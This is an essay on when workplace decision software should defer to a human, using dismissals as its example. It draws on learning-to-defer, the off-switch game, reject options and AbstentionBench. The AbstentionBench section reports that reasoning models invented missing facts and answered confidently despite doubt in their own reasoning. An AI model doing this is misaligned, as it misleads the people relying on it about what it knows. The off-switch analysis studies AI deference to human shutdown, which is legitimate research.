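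Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose a method called learning to defer, which takes the human reviewer's mistakes into account when training the system. The system learns to hand over the cases that the reviewer is likely to handle better, whereas older methods train it to hand over those where its confidence is low. They prove that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer does equally well on every decision. They give the example of software that is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the software should make the decision despite its low confidence.

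Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact condition. When all mistakes count equally, the system should defer if

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

Here x is what the system knows about the case, Y is the right answer and M is the person's answer. The left side is the system's chance of being right if it gives its best answer, and the right side is the person's chance. Suppose software has an 80% chance of being right about each of two workers, one on the day shift and one on the night shift. The day manager is right about 90% of cases like the day worker's, and the night manager is right about 70% of cases like the night worker's. The software should pass the day worker's case to the manager and decide the night worker's itself, although it is equally unsure about both.

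To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer that it can give. For each past case, the system incurs a penalty

L = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] log q(defer)

where q is the probability the system assigns to each possible output, y is the right answer and m is what the person decided. The term 1[m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the system can reduce its penalty only by finding the right answer itself. When the person was right, it can also reduce the penalty by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the average penalty leads to the condition above. The method needs a record of the person's past decisions, but not the extra information she may have used to make them.

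Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had no good data on real decision-makers, so they used a second program with some extra information to simulate the human. In one test they made this simulated human unreliable about younger defendants by reversing 30% of its answers for that group. The system learned to hand over more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. The best combinations were more accurate than either program alone, even though the simulated human was less accurate overall than the system.

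That is encouraging, but real managers get tired, learn and change jobs. Researchers are still extending the method, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers sets of experts that change. Dismissals are a more basic problem, because training requires the right answer to every past case. The method could work for forecasts of lateness, but no firm has a record of which dismissals were justified. If a firm uses its managers' own decisions as the right answers, the managers are by definition never wrong, and the condition for deferring is always met.

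### Deferring to an employer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* why a machine would ever let a person stop it. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Let the action be worth +4 to the human with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

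- act at once: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2
- switch off: 0
- let a faultless human decide: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks its action could either help or harm. It gains because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the robot is certain what the human wants, it has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. They add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

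If the human errs with probability e in either direction, the expected value of deferring is 3.2(1 − e) − 2e, or 3.2 − 5.2e. Deferring is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1.2, which means the human must get fewer than about 38% of cases wrong.

That limit depends on both kinds of error being equally likely. A reviewer who approves everything makes mistakes only about the harmful actions, and deferring to her is worth 1.2, exactly the same as acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth U is

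1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

and a larger β means a more error-prone human. With β = 4, she would block 27% of the good actions but allow only 8% of the harmful ones, and deferring would be worth about 2.2.

In a dismissal, the human in the game is the employer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human to a company and the robot to its employee. The game therefore counts only value to the employer, whose interests are not the worker's. If a dismissal is worth 4 to the firm and −30 to the worker, a faultless employer in this sense approves it. When the callous manager moved the dispatch worker's start to seven o'clock, such a robot would have checked whether he really wanted the change, found that he did, and gone ahead.

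A kinder employer may be unable to correct the machine. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the assumption that the human knows what the action is worth and only the robot is unsure. The dispatch worker's manager doesn't know about her mother, so he may approve a dismissal that he would regret if he did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that other sources could change what the robot should do. The worker is the obvious other source here, so a system that defers should make sure that somebody hears from her before the manager decides. Where her interests conflict with the firm's, it would help if she could appeal to someone who gains nothing from her leaving.

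### When a confident system should still stop

Most of these methods make a system defer when it is in doubt. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a case is ambiguous if the right label for cases like it is unclear, and novel if the training data contained few or no cases like it. A worker whose record looks half careless and half unlucky would be an ambiguous case, and the first worker on a new shift pattern would be a novel one.

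The dispatch worker is neither. Her record of eleven late arrivals, each of about twenty minutes, is a familiar one, and most people with such a record are probably late again. A system might correctly give a 97% chance that she will be late next month. It doesn't have the reason for her lateness, and a list of clock-in times doesn't show that a reason is missing.

An employer can deal with this by programming the software to recommend nothing until the file contains the worker's own account, or a note that somebody asked her and she preferred not to give one. This rule is easy to program and works whatever the forecast's confidence level. It would have delayed Luna's recommendation, since nobody had recorded why the employee kept coming late. A manager in a hurry could type "no reason given" without asking, so the worker should confirm the entry.

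Some decisions should also go to a person even when no information is missing. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that certain choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Her test is to improve one option slightly, which would settle the choice if the two were exactly equal. A manager might know everything about the warehouse worker and still be unable to rank her nine good years against the two stoppages that her colleagues had to put up with. Learning that one of the stoppages was a minute shorter than he thought wouldn't help him decide, so his options are not equally good.

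No single score can represent this. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and adding a little to one breaks a tie. A system that scores both options will therefore nearly always rank one above the other, and it may do so confidently if past managers all happened to choose the same way.

Some philosophers reply that there is always a right answer and people just fail to see it, or that "better" is too vague a word for these comparisons. An employer doesn't have to settle that dispute. A system can work with a range of weights and defer when the answer depends on which weight it uses. Say a firm values a year of good service at between 1 and 3 points and counts 8 points against a worker for each stoppage. A worker with nine good years and two stoppages has 9 to 27 points in her favour and 16 against. She would be dismissed at the lowest weight and kept at the highest,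 so a person should decide. With twenty good years she would have at least 20 points in her favour, and the system could recommend keeping her whatever the weight.

This only approximates Chang's idea, because somebody still had to choose the 1 and the 3. But it shows why tossing a coin to break the tie would be a poor substitute for a manager. Chang thinks that when reasons run out, people can commit themselves to one option and so partly make themselves who they are. A firm that keeps the worker commits itself to being an employer that values long service, and someone with the authority to speak for the firm has to make that commitment.

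### Who waits for a person

Deferral can treat groups of people differently even if the rule mentions none of them. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine systems that withhold a prediction when they are too unsure of it. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain either way and 1 when p is 0.5. If the limit is about 0.72, the system withholds its prediction when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and an official decides without it.

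Lenders often have less or worse data about people from groups they used to turn away. Predictions about those people tend to be less certain, so more of these applicants go to manual review, wait longer and depend on the habits of a particular loan officer. Two applicants with similar finances may go through different procedures because the model was trained on fewer people like one of them. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful indirect discrimination in Britain.

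Sargeant and colleagues think that British law favours what they call selective friction, in which the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process. But an official may ignore the flag or use it as an excuse to refuse someone whose prediction was narrowly favourable. They cite research by Angelova and others, in which most overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who already had advantages, though a few decision-makers beat the algorithm. They also discuss a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court required five written warnings with every report from a tool that predicts reoffending. Critics doubted that the warnings would do much, since judges had little ability to evaluate the tool and would still see its score. The article is a legal analysis of two hypothetical systems, so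 it can't show how often any of this happens.

A loan applicant doesn't get the money until somebody decides, but an employee facing dismissal who stays at work on full pay keeps her wages during the review, and the employer bears the delay. Human review may well be the better outcome for her. The people at a disadvantage would then be those dismissed without human review because the software's confidence was high. However, a driver whose account stays frozen during the review is in the same position as the loan applicant.

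An employer should therefore record which workers go through which process and who is harmed by the wait. If 30% of the night shift's cases go to review and only 5% of the day shift's, the software may be estimating probabilities badly for night workers. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model or setting separate limits for different groups. Either would be fairer than making one group wait because of a modelling mistake.

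### Do language models stop when they should?

Chow's rule is for systems that produce a probability. A language model produces text, and an employer who asks one whether to dismiss the dispatch worker needs it to notice that the question leaves something out. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 to which no definite answer was possible. In one of their examples, a dog owner gives a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much of the drug to use, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model passed if it admitted that it didn't know, expressed doubt, or pointed out what was missing. The main measure was

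recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstained ÷ all unanswerable questions

Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out facts about the patient. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and some gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models have some internal understanding that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. If that is right, a developer could use the internal signal to trigger deferral.

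The way developers train these models probably explains part of the problem. Reasoning training typically rewards a correct final answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model can only gain by guessing. In Chow's terms, the developer has then penalized a review as heavily as a mistake, so the system should never defer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of one model family and found that the training stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced abstention. They suggest including uncertain problems in the training.

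These models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are no longer current, and none of the questions concerned dismissals. The grading was also imperfect. Another language model decided whether each reply counted as abstaining, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. The MediQ result is the most worrying for an employer, because a personnel file is also an incomplete description of a person. A carefully written prompt did make the models abstain more often, and an employer could easily try that. The models also rarely abstained on questions they could have answered, so there was room to make them more cautious.

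### Four ways to divide the work

After choosing the triggers, an employer must also decide what the software does in cases that don't meet them and what it hands over in cases that do.

| Design | What it would do about the dispatch worker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline to advise on whether to dismiss her | Her manager may decide on a hunch, or ask another program |
| Gather facts only | List the eleven late arrivals, note that nobody has asked why, and invite her to explain | Whoever chooses the facts to list can steer the result |
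| Recommend, with reasons for and against | Forecast more lateness, and set out the cases for dismissal and for an 8:30 start | Her manager may follow it without thinking |
| Decide, with an appeal | Dismiss her and tell her how to object | She loses her income first, and may be too ashamed to appeal |

A system should refuse when there is no suitable person to defer to. If the callous manager asks for a start time that the worker can't meet, deferring returns the decision to him. A system should also refuse if nobody who receives its recommendation has the power to reject it.

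The developer of a language model can impose a limit like this on every customer, either by training the model to decline or by writing terms of use that forbid dismissals without human review. The terms depend on the customer's honesty, because a developer that sees only text can't easily tell whether a review took place. Training can make a model too cautious, so that it also refuses to help a dismissed worker who wants to know whether she has a claim. A good policy would distinguish between helping someone make the decision and helping the person it affects.

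A system that only gathers facts can search the time clock, the rota, the handbook and the bus timetable faster than a manager can, and it leaves him free to form his own view. But it could mislead him by listing eleven late arrivals and omitting five years of punctuality. The worker should see the same list and be able to add to it. She should also be able to choose between typing her reason into a form and telling her manager, because she might find typing easier or might trust her manager more than the form.

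Recommendations are riskier, and adding an explanation may not make them safer. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was right. An explanation that gives only the reasons for dismissal could easily have that effect. If it also gave the best case for a later start, the manager might compare the two, though he could still skip to the recommendation at the end.

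Letting a system act first and people object afterwards has worked in at least one place. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism from articles without asking anyone. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study by Jason Thatcher and colleagues, published in January 2026, of ClueBot's introduction. The program was catching about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it also overruled human editors, and many objected. They couldn't change the program themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The committee went back to the developers, who adjusted the program. Error rates fell, and editors gained formal ways to challenge its decisions.

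Those appeals corrected single mistakes and also changed the program, so later editors benefited too. Likewise, when a worker gets her dismissal reversed because of a cancelled bus, her employer should change how the software treats cancelled buses. Thatcher himself draws the comparison with work, but it has limits. An editor can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds and loses nothing in the meantime, while a dismissed worker may miss her rent while she waits. The debates were also public, so editors could see what had happened to others, whereas a dismissed worker usually doesn't know who else the software got wrong.

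Deciding first therefore suits decisions that an employer can quickly and completely undo, such as assigning a shift, but not a dismissal. For dismissals, the evidence favours having the software gather facts while the manager hears the worker and writes down a provisional view before seeing any forecast. The software could still act alone in the worker's or claimant's favour, by closing a case when the record contains an obvious clock error or by renewing a benefit whose conditions the claimant clearly meets.

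### Delay, needless referrals and blame

If the software passes a manager twenty cases a week and he can hear only eight, the backlog grows by twelve a week. After ten weeks, 120 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait fifteen weeks. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related approach that limits the share of cases a system may pass on. A firm using it could give the eight hearings to the least certain cases and let the software settle the other twelve. That makes sense for sorting photographs, but with dismissals it is better to leave the other twelve people at work until the firm has time to hear them, and if it can't spare the time, it is trying to dismiss too many people.

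Delay is a more serious objection when the person waiting has no income. A welfare office can avoid most of the delay by letting software approve clear claims immediately and passing a case to a human only when the software would refuse or stop a payment.

A system can also defer too often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with too little confidence in its own estimates will be ineffective. A manager who gets a yellow flag on every file will stop noticing the flags, and may turn to a less careful program that always gives him an answer. An employer can check whether a system defers too often by counting how often a review changes the outcome, as long as planted test files have shown that the reviewer reads the cases.

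The objection about blame is harder to meet, because deferral can turn a supervisor into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system's failures, and the law can encourage this. Sargeant and colleagues point out that Britain's rules on automated decisions apply safeguards only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a firm has a reason to add a reviewer even if she does nothing useful. They recommend recording how uncertain the system was, whether it raised a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

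For dismissals, the record should also show what was missing from the file when the system passed it on, how long the reviewer had, and what the reviewer was allowed to change. If the dispatch worker later took her case to a tribunal, the judge could see that the supervisor who signed the dismissal had four minutes, a list of clock-in times and no authority to offer an 8:30 start. The firm would then have to explain why it had arranged the review that way.
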